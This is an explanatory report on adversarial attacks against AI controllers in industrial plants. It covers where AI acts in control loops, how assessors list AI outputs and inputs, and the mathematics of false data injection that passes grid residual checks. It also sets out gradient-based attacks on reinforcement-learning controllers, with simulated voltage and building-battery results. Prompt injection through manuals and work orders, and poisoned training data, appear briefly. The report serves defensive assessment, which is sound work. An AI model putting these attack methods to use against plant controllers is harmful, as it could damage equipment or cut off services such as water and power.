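# Adversarial attacks on AI in industrial control systems and their physical consequences

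## How industrial control works and where AI now acts in it

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical equipment, such as the valves of a refinery or the pumps of a waterworks. Engineers call them operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computers that handle email and accounts. Most of these systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Some operators have now added artificial intelligence, mainly models that learn from plant data, to detect faults, suggest better settings or adjust the equipment directly.

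An adversarial attack on such a model alters its input data, training data or prompts so that its output is wrong while the software runs normally. In a plant, that output may be used to operate a valve. Whether the attack can cause damage or an outage depends on the components between the model and the valve, which are much the same across industries.

### One loop, from sensor to valve

In a tank that has to stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value (here 50%), and computes a correction. An actuator, here a motorised valve on the inlet pipe, carries out the correction. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives cycle times for such control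 loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

The usual rule for computing the correction is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. Write $e$ for the error, meaning the setpoint minus the reading. The signal to the valve is then

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. None of this needs AI, but the loop is already vulnerable because $e$ is the controller's only information about the tank. If the sensor reads three points low, the controller keeps adding water until the reading reaches 50%, when the real level is 53%. Deliberately replacing true measurements with false ones is called false data injection, and it can work against both PID loops and neural networks.

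The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. A large site has many controllers running nested loops, in which the output of a slower loop becomes the setpoint of a faster one. Many plants also run advanced process control (APC) above the PID loops. This software typically uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate several loops. In *From Automation to Autonomy*, a talk for the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, Chai (2026) said that one mining company with more than 30 sites had 3,000 basic regulatory controllers, 100 advanced ones and 10 optimisers above those.

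Operators monitor the process through screens that display readings and alarms and let them change setpoints. The screens connect to a supervisory system, which takes one of two common forms. A distributed control system (DCS) connects the controllers and screens of a single plant. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does a similar job over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid. In an example from NIST, the control centre polls its remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed.

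Plants with dangerous processes add a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a preset limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from the controls, so that a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, and a few combine them in one device, so an assessor has to check the separation at each site.

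### The Purdue levels

Engineers use the Purdue model to describe where a device sits, from the physical equipment at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies, assigns typical uses of AI to these levels.

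| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data from which models learn |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS and operator screens for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
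| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian (the store of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of office and plant data |

This scheme places mostly predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. None of its examples at levels 2 and 3 has a model writing settings into the process, but several companies now use models this way. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) places Yokogawa's AI controller on a dedicated station between levels 2 and 3, where it exchanges data with the DCS.

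### Monitoring, advising, controlling

The level says where a model runs. For judging an attack, what happens to its output matters more.

An AI monitor watches plant data or network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are piloting one at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a coking unit, which cracks heavy oil residue. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the monitor forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the ordinary alarms. A wrong output does not itself move a valve, but a false alarm takes up operators' attention and may lead them to stop a healthy unit. A missed event does harm mainly where staff have come to rely on the monitor and watch the plant less closely, a dependency that CISA lists among the risks.

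An advisory model recommends settings, and a person decides whether to use them. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses such models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. They draw on more than a million process simulations that the company ran beforehand, and they return a recommendation within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported in November 2026 that daily steam use on one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the model. Wrong advice affects the process only if the operator follows it, but the operator may lack the time or knowledge to recognize the error. CISA warns that false information reaching decision makers could cause unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts. It also warns that people who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they would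 need when it fails.

A controlling model sends its output to the equipment without anyone's approval. Its control authority is the range and speed of physical change that its output can cause without that approval. A wrong output becomes a wrong setpoint or valve position at the next cycle. How far the process then moves depends first on the limits engineers have placed around the model, then on alarms, operators and the safety system. CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

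An AI system's role can change. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how staff at Google's data centres began carrying out AI recommendations in 2016, and how Google later gave the AI direct control of cooling. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of its models' results to the control system. A monitoring system also has control authority over a pump if its alarm stops the pump automatically. An assessor has to trace where a system's output goes, because the product's label is a poor guide to its role.

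### The ENEOS Materials column

A distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is one of the most fully documented cases of a learning model in direct control. The company makes synthetic rubber, and the column purifies butadiene, a raw material for it, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from upstream processes supplies part of the energy, and steam supplies the rest.

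Two valves that control the waste heat were difficult to manage. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible, because steam costs money, but each adjustment affected the liquid level in the column, and an unsteady level can spoil the product. Weather and changes in the feed also disturbed this balance. Chai reports that the plant had tried model-based control and rule-based automation on these valves without success. Operators therefore adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

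In August 2020 the plant, then owned by JSR Corporation, began a joint trial with Yokogawa. The trial used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually learns a rule for what to do in each situation. Trial and error on a working column would be dangerous and expensive, so the team built a simulator from plant data and trained the model there. According to Chai, the training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles. Engineers then examined the model's behaviour and sent it back for more training when they could not easily explain an action or saw no clear energy benefit.

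For the next six months, the model only proposed valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled that operators phoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now feel comfortable with it, and one interviewee put its reliability at 100%. But operators who have learned that the AI's strange valve movements are usually sound may be slower to step in when someone has caused one by altering the readings.

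The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the company formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa user conference that by 2026 the model had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

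ENEOS Materials left its existing protections in place, and in Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain what the model can do. The alarms in the distributed control system (DCS) stay active, as do the interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operations. Operators can switch the AI off and return to normal DCS operation.

All these figures come from the operator and its supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored the trade-press account. The sources are also unclear about change control. The 2023 release states that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, while the later case page describes a revised model that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but an assessor would want to know which version ran when, and who approved it. More important for this report,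 none of these accounts describes a test with deliberately falsified readings. Four years of operation through seasonal and feed changes is good evidence that the model copes with natural disturbances, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to disturbances an attacker had tailored to it.

### Other plants with AI in the loop

Yokogawa has since applied the method at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement-learning agents there jointly control acid gas removal, in which a chemical called amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes a similar rollout, in which the agents were trained and evaluated in a simulator, then connected to the existing control system to use its safety functions, and given control of the unit in three phases. Initial results show 10 to 15% lower amine and steam use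 and about 5% lower electricity use. Unlike the two valves at Yokkaichi, acid gas removal is the unit's core process.

A separate company in the same group, ENEOS Corporation, runs a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery with AI it developed with the Japanese firm Preferred Networks. Continuous autonomous operation began in January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The task involves 24 key operational factors and as many as 930 sensors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

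In refining more widely, the AI is usually one step further from the valve. The American supplier Imubit sells optimisers that calculate setpoints and pass them to the plant's existing APC, or to the DCS where no APC exists. Engineers set the limits and operators can take over at any time. Imubit's *Customers and results* reports more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide and names the Central European oil company MOL among the users. In one anonymous example, the optimiser adjusts the feed and the bed temperatures every 10 minutes in a hydrocracker, a reactor that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels under hydrogen. Staff previously set the reaction's severity by hand from a weekly plan. A false reading that staff once had days to notice could now affect a new setpoint within minutes.

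Data centres are the other established case. Meta trained a reinforcement-learning model on a physics-based simulator of a data centre. In a pilot, the model cut supply-fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled sites. The page describes the model as helping to "inform the design and operations" of cooling, but does not specify how much of its output reaches the equipment without review.

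### What remains rare

The models in these plants are specialised to take in numbers and put out settings. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, almost never do this job. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) reports that they are rarely used as direct controllers, and then only in slow processes that tolerate delay, such as a greenhouse, mainly to probe what the models can do. A second review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), found that experiments had mostly stayed in simulation or on small hardware, with minimal industrial testing. Speed is one obstacle. Another is that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's answers, so the same reading can produce different actions. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

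Models that keep learning by experiment in a live plant are also uncommon. Donepudi and colleagues describe collecting two years of process history, building a simulator, training the model on it and only then installing the result, although they liken Yokogawa's algorithm to an engineer who is "constantly learning". *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a German research factory, leaves learning during operation to future work because that would require methods for exploring safely. To corrupt a model's training, an attacker would therefore usually have to reach the historical data or the simulator before the model is installed.

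For now, language models enter industrial work mostly through engineering software. On 1 December 2026, Emerson, an American automation company, announced agents that help with process simulation and refinery planning at the user's direction, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026). Other companies are developing agents that would work more closely with the equipment. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they were developing agents that would monitor control systems and "recommend or initiate" corrective actions while staff kept control of critical decisions. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* does not specify which actions an agent could start by itself.

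## Finding out what the AI can change and who can alter its inputs

An assessment starts with two lists. The output list records everything the AI can change and what stands between each output and the equipment. The input list records everything the AI reads or has learned from, and who could alter it. It helps to finish the output list first, because the inputs need much less attention if none of the outputs can disturb the process.

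In a Takepoint Research survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi, which sells security products for industrial networks, was one of the survey's sponsors.

### Listing the outputs

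An assessor should work from the configuration of the PLC or DCS, which shows every data point the AI's account can write to. Suppliers' documents usually describe only the points the design requires. Any extra write permission counts as control authority even if the model has never used it, because an attacker who took over the account could use it.

For each output, the list gives the range of values, how often they can change, and every limit, person or protective device in between. It also helps to convert the output into a physical rate. Take an invented station that pumps drinking water up to a 2,000 m³ tank. Every 15 minutes an AI decides how many of its three pumps should run, trying to pump when electricity is cheap. Each pump delivers 200 m³ an hour. The town draws 300 m³ an hour by day and 100 at night. The tank level $h$, in per cent, changes at

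$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 100\,\frac{Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}}{V}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the flow from the pumps, $Q_{\text{out}}$ the town's use and $V$ the volume of the tank. If the AI runs all three pumps at night, the level rises by 25 percentage points an hour. A float switch that works independently of the AI stops the pumps at 95%, so the tank doesn't overflow. If the AI stops every pump during the day, the level falls by 15 points an hour, and the only protection is an alarm at 30%. A tank that was 60% full would reach the alarm after two hours, which leaves the staff two more hours to start a pump by hand.

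| Output | Range | Speed | What stands between it and the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pumps running | 0 to 3 | Every 15 minutes | Float switch at 95%; alarm and operators at 30% |
| Bearing-fault alarm | On or off for each pump | Within a second | Nothing: the PLC stops the pump |
| Recommended outlet pressure | 4 to 6 bar | Once a shift | An operator types it in; the PLC rejects values outside the range |

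Three false bearing alarms would stop all three pumps, and faster than the pump scheduler could.

### How many systems can write to the controls

The best recent figures on write access come from a 2026 survey by Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether the AI could do so. If both 26% figures are shares of the 37%, roughly a tenth of organisations know they have AI with write access, and another tenth have AI but don't know whether it has write access.

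These numbers are a rough guide at best. Neither Help Net Security nor the announcement of the results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The announcement thanks a sponsor, which is probably the industrial security vendor OPSWAT, because a director of product marketing there presented the results with Hoffman.

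A larger survey, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, suggests that broad use is still uncommon. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 19% of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders used AI in four or more operational areas. This is compatible with Hoffman's 37%, because a company piloting a single optimiser would count towards that figure but not the 19%.

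Write access is uncertain because a typical installation combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and Hoffman found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An assessor therefore has to ask all three suppliers and check their answers against the controller's own permissions. An AI with write access could send a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or make a change too fast for the process to absorb. Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller to stop both.

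### Tracing the inputs

To build the input list, the assessor traces every data source back to the person or instrument that first produced the value, and asks at each step who could change it.

Field sensors are the inputs closest to the process. Someone who can reach a sensor can mislead the model without touching a network, for example by warming a thermometer. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists this as an attack technique. Its D3FEND entry, *Physical Environment Access*, defines it as influencing a model through the place where its data originate. After such an attack, the same false value reaches the operator's screen, the controller and the AI. Only an independent check can reveal the error, such as a second instrument or the volume pumped in minus the volume drawn out. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs with alternative sensors, including their own senses.

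The readings reach the AI over a network. Yokogawa's AI controller needs only one link to the distributed control system (DCS), using the industrial data-exchange standard OPC, according to the company's Karthik Gopalakrishnan in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Chemical Processing, 2025). An intruder who controlled such a link could falsify the readings sent to the AI while the operators' screens stayed correct. Comparing the AI's log with the DCS's would reveal the difference. But an intruder with that much access can often also send commands to the controllers, and would then have little need to deceive the AI.

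Stored plant history is usually easier to access, because analysts keep copies of it on business networks. More than 70% of attacks on OT begin in IT networks, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026), which summarises research by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory. In the incidents analysed, intruders spent an average of 185 days in the preparatory phase, long enough to study a plant's records and, where permissions allow, edit them. Comparing the copy with the original in the control network can reveal such edits.

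When the AI is a cloud service, the vendor's staff could alter its inputs, as could anyone who has stolen one of their logins, and the vendor may own the logs that would show the change. CISA advises operators to find out how AI vendors access operators' data, especially from abroad, and to write security duties into cloud contracts. It also recommends that the plant push data out, so that the AI has no standing connection into the OT network. This works for AI that only monitors or advises, but a cloud model that adjusts equipment needs a return path, which belongs on both the list of what the AI can change and the list of who can alter its inputs. CISA also warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a site can have AI that nobody there chose to install.

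Language models also take documents and operator text as inputs. A contractor's manual or an emailed work order becomes an input as soon as the model can read it, and whoever wrote it can attempt prompt injection. An attacker without computer access can still phone an operator and persuade them to enter a false figure. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff, such as a phone call in a cloned voice. The false entry may look normal until someone searches for the matching work order.

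Training data and the model file often cross the site boundary. Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa builds and trains its models offsite and installs a small program at the plant. In an arrangement like this, the supplier's engineers handle both the plant data and the finished model. Live readings may look normal even if the training data were poisoned. A digital signature can reveal changes made to the model file after the supplier signed it, but not changes made before.

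The routes such a file would take are becoming more common entry points. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of SANS respondents naming supply-chain compromise as an entry point rose from 21% to 30%, and the share naming removable media, such as the USB drives that carry updates into isolated plants, rose from 15% to 24%. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites an IBM study of company systems in general, in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

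### Outside feeds

Weather forecasts and electricity prices can be easier for an attacker to reach than a controller, though they look harmless by comparison. A well-run plant protects its controllers with several layers of network security, but it lets the weather feed through all of them from a source it doesn't administer. An attacker who altered the feed at the provider would need no access to the plant, and if many sites bought the same forecast, one alteration would affect them all.

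Network rules do not protect a model from false data sent over an approved connection. The ISA/IEC 62443 security standards divide a plant into zones and allow only explicitly approved communication between them, which stops a model from contacting an unknown server. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants following these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". But if a model uses a price feed, the plant has to approve that connection, and false prices can arrive over it as easily as true ones.

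Forecasts are also hard to check. A site can compare today's reported temperature with its own thermometer, but it can't check tomorrow's forecast price until the next day. At the invented pumping station, an altered forecast showing expensive electricity tonight and cheap electricity tomorrow could lead the AI to postpone filling the tank. Every number in the forecast could be plausible. Comparing it with a second provider's forecast would expose the change, unless both providers buy from the same source.

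The assessor also has to find out where each input value comes from. Gopalakrishnan mentions ambient temperature among the inputs to the controller at the ENEOS column. A plant might get that temperature from an on-site thermometer or from a weather service, and different people could alter it in each case.

This argument is based on how networks are laid out, not on recorded attacks through feeds. It also fails at badly protected sites. Palo Alto Networks and its partners identified 19.6 million OT devices and services on the public internet in 2024. If a controller is among them, an attacker can target it directly without tampering with the weather forecast. Tampering with a feed can affect the equipment only as far as the model relies on that feed and the limits on the model's output allow.

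### What the attacker knows and wants

The same access is worth more to an attacker who understands the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that NIST published, distinguish three degrees of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the results.
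- A grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture without the parameters, or data that resemble the training set.

For a plant, the grey-box case deserves the most thought because a stolen copy of the historian is very nearly the training set. An attacker could use it to train a proxy model offline and develop false readings against that model, preparation that CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes as specific to attacks on machine learning. CISA adds that centralised plant data could help an attacker plan a more targeted effect on the process. Read access to the historian therefore belongs on the map, even for people who cannot change its data.

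Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This reasoning fits a public chatbot better than an AI controlling a distillation column. Without a proxy model, an attacker would have to alter live readings and watch how the valves responded, and each attempt could alert the staff. White-box tests are still worthwhile because they show how the model performs in the worst case. The assessor should record the attacker knowledge assumed in each test alongside the result, and distinguish it from what a real attacker is likely to know.

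The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models into three groups by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks make the model produce wrong outputs. Availability attacks disrupt access to the model, for example by slowing it down. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions the developer built in.

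Availability, integrity and privacy attacks are classified by their effect on the model, which may differ from their effect on the plant. An availability attack may cause no outage if the plant falls back on its ordinary controls. An integrity attack that keeps the pumps off can leave a town without water. A privacy attack has no direct physical effect, but the stolen information can give a black-box attacker white-box knowledge of the model. The map therefore needs a second entry for what the attacker wants from the process, such as damage, an outage, spoiled product, higher costs or cover for another intrusion.

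### What the catalogues cover

MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS catalogues what intruders do inside industrial control systems. Its techniques include false reporting messages, changed parameters and unauthorised commands, and the impacts it lists include loss of control, loss of safety and damage to property. Of the three main references, it is the best for identifying an attack's physical consequences. Its techniques apply whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network receives a false reading, so it does little to explain how a small change to an input could produce a large error in a learned model.

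MITRE ATLAS does the same job for attacks on AI. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a total of 16 tactics and 101 main techniques in August 2026, up from the 84 techniques that Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted the previous November. The MITRE ATLAS definition of model access helps with the input list because it covers everything from full knowledge of the internals to being present where the data originate.

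Much of the recent growth in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has been outside industrial control. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes wider coverage of language models and agents, and the first attack exercises Cunningham and Dotter helped to develop included prompt injection against company chatbots. ATLAS has only one short paragraph on tampering with the physical environment, and D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet link that technique to any digital artefact, such as a file or message, that a defender could examine. The paper also describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter is useful for setting priorities, but a technique that is mature against chatbots may be untried against a pump controller.

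The NIST taxonomy is better for describing an attack precisely than for finding one. It lists six capabilities an attacker might have:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of the data it reads in use
- control of source code
- the ability to query the model
- control, or lack of it, over the labels on training examples

It excludes conventional attacks on the platform, which it leaves to other taxonomies, and faults that arise without an attacker. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept.

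Describing an attack that uses a false price forecast at the pumping station would take all three references. ATLAS covers the route to the model, NIST's terms describe an integrity attack through data the model reads in use, and ATT&CK for ICS names the impact on the water supply. The rate at which the tank would empty, 15 points an hour, isn't in any of them and has to come from the site's own output list.

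### A completed input map

The table below completes the assessment's first step for the invented station.

| Input | Who could alter it | Access needed | How it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level sensor | Anyone at the tank | Entry to the site | Level disagrees with water pumped minus water used |
| Readings sent to the AI | Intruder or maintenance contractor | Login on the control network | AI's log differs from the PLC's |
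| Stored demand history | Analysts, IT staff or a thief of their logins | Business network | Copy differs from the original |
| Cloud demand forecast | Vendor's staff or a thief of their logins | Vendor's account | Forecast departs from recent use |
| Electricity price forecast | Provider or someone who breaks into it | None at the station | Second provider disagrees |
| Operators' notes on planned demand | Operators or a caller who deceives one | A telephone | No matching work order |
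| Training data | Supplier's engineers | Supplier's data store | Perhaps never in normal operation |
| Model file | Supplier or whoever carries the update | Supplier's systems or a USB drive | Signature check fails, unless the change came before signing |

The price forecast should be among the first inputs tested. Altering it requires no access to the station, and it influences how many pumps run, which is the output that could empty the tank.

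Assessors often make the mistake of accepting the word "advisory" without checking what operators do. If the station's log shows that staff entered 398 of the last 400 recommended pressures, most of them within seconds, the recommendation works as a setpoint and should be grouped with the direct outputs. A high acceptance rate can also mean that the advice was good. The assessor should therefore ask what information on the screen would lead an operator to refuse a bad value, because an operator without such information is not a safeguard.

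Assessors also tend to count two readings as independent even when they share a source. A second display of the same level provides no independent check if it draws on the same sensor or passes through the same gateway. Missing data are also easy to overlook. When a feed stops, some systems reuse the last value without warning, so an attacker who can only block the feed may still be able to keep the model working from outdated data.

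The model's secrecy is a weak reason to assume a black-box attacker, because the supplier has the model, and former contractors and other customers running the same version may have it too. The lists also go out of date, since a software update can switch on write access or add a data source without any change to the pumps. The site should repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changes the product.

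## Measuring how far altered readings move an AI controller

An assessor needs to know how much an altered reading would matter, as well as who could alter it. Grid engineers worked on this problem before learned controllers were common. Their central result explains how false readings can pass a control centre's own error check, and it applies to anything that uses those readings, including an AI.

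### False data injection

A grid control centre can't measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates some of them. In state estimation, software collects readings from meters across the network and computes the state, mainly the voltages at each point, that fits them best. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ the true state, $e$ the meter errors and $H$ a matrix that converts a state into the readings it would produce. The software then compares the actual readings with those its estimate $\hat{x}$ implies. The size of the difference, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, is called the residual. If it exceeds a threshold, some readings contradict others, and the software looks for a bad meter.

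Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows $H$ can pass this check with errors of any size. The attacker chooses an error $c$ for the estimate and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimator is linear, so the estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$. The new difference is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

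which is the same as before. The estimated state is wrong by $c$, and the residual hasn't changed.

Suppose two meters on the same line both read 100. The software uses their average as its estimate and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 2. If an attacker raises one meter to 105, the estimate becomes 102.5. Each meter differs from it by 2.5, so the residual is $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2}$, or about 3.5, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker raises both meters to 105, the estimate becomes 105 and the residual is zero, so there is no alarm. A third meter that the attacker couldn't reach, still reading 100, would bring the residual to about 4.1 and trigger the alarm.

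The check tests only whether the readings agree, so the attacker has to alter every meter that would otherwise disagree, which may be only a few. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. In most cases, they could put a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 of the 1,122 meters. They acknowledged that the attack is still difficult, because a grid's configuration is hard to obtain and the attacker has to alter the readings before the estimator uses them.

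Their proof uses a linear approximation, but the equations of a real grid are nonlinear. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, give the equivalent attack for a nonlinear model $h$:

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$$

Here the attacker also needs the current estimate $\hat{x}$, because the same error $c$ requires different false readings as the load changes.

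### From a false reading to a wrong action

If a learned controller uses the estimate, the attacker can choose the error that does the most harm to the controller's decisions. An adversarial input to a controller is a bounded change to its observations that makes its action worse. If $s$ is the list of observations, the controller receives

$$s_{\text{adv}} = s + \eta, \qquad |\eta_i| \le \delta \text{ for every } i$$

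where $\eta$ is the change and $\delta$ the most the attacker can alter any one value. The bound stands for whatever would expose a larger change, such as an alarm limit or an operator who knows the process.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose a controller multiplies each of 40 scaled readings by a weight of size 0.5, some positive and some negative, and adds the results. An error of 0.01 in one reading moves the output by only 0.005. But if an attacker raises every reading with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every reading with a negative weight by the same amount, all 40 errors move the output in the same direction, for a total of $40 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.20$. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the output by about $\sqrt{40} \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$.

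If all inputs have equal weights, coordinated errors move the controller's output $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random errors of the same size, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The ratio is about 6 for 40 inputs. For the 930 sensors at the Kawasaki refinery unit, it would be about 30 if the weights were equal and an attacker could alter every sensor. Good performance under ordinary sensor noise is therefore weak evidence of how a controller would perform under a deliberate attack.

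The number of readings an attacker can alter matters just as much. An attacker who controls only 4 of the 40 readings can move the output by 0.02, which is less than the usual effect of random noise in all 40. A gateway that carries every reading therefore deserves more attention than any single sensor.

The effect also depends on how the plant uses the output. Suppose the scheduler at the hypothetical pumping station computes how many pumps to run and rounds to the nearest whole number. A shift from 2.4 to 2.6 starts a third pump, while an equal shift from 2.1 to 2.3 leaves two running.

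In a neural network, the effective weights vary with operating conditions. A white-box attacker can compute them for the current observations as a gradient, which shows how fast, and in which direction, each input would worsen the action. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full $\delta$ in its harmful direction:

$$\eta = \delta \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

where $J$ is a measure of how bad the action is. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and brings back any input that has passed the limit.

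### Tests on voltage and building control

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tried both methods on a simulated 123-bus distribution network, the local part of a grid that serves customers. Once an hour, a reinforcement-learning controller adjusted 20 solar inverters, along with batteries, capacitors and transformer taps, to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value. Over 50 simulated days without an attack, it allowed an average of 0.54 voltage violations an hour. When an attacker could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal, the single-step attack raised the average to 2.50 violations an hour and the repeated-step attack to 4.53.

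The repeated-step attack caused more voltage violations with smaller changes to the readings. It changed 44% of the altered readings by the maximum allowed, compared with 92% for the single-step attack. However, the single-step attack reduced the controller's reward more, because the reward also counts power losses and equipment switching. Judging the attacks by reward alone would therefore have made the single-step attack look like the greater threat to voltage safety.

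The 10% bound is generous to the attacker, because it lets a reading of exactly nominal voltage appear as 90% of nominal, twice the permitted deviation of 5%. On a real network, many readings like that would probably set off alarms, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could cause these violations unnoticed. Repeating the test with a bound of 1 or 2% would be more informative.

Chung and Zhang also tried adversarial training, which exposes the controller to altered readings as it learns. The table gives total violations over 50 simulated days.

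| Controller trained on | Under single-step attack | Under repeated-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| True readings only | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Single-step attacks | 0 | 257 |
| Repeated-step attacks | 0 | 0 |

After the training, the reward in normal operation improved slightly. But the test used only the two attacks the researchers had used for training, with the same bound. The 257 violations in the second row show that training against a weaker attack gave incomplete protection against a stronger one.

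The physical stakes are usually lower in buildings. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) tested a controller that charges and discharges one building's battery, in a simulator driven by real-world data. Their simplest attack aimed only to change the controller's action. It succeeded at nearly every step but had little effect on electricity use, because a slightly different charging rate does little harm. A second attack steered the controller towards the worst action at each step. It more than tripled consumption, but the distortion of the readings was obvious. A third attack swapped charging and discharging. It had more than twice the effect of the simplest attack and distorted the readings by a similar amount.

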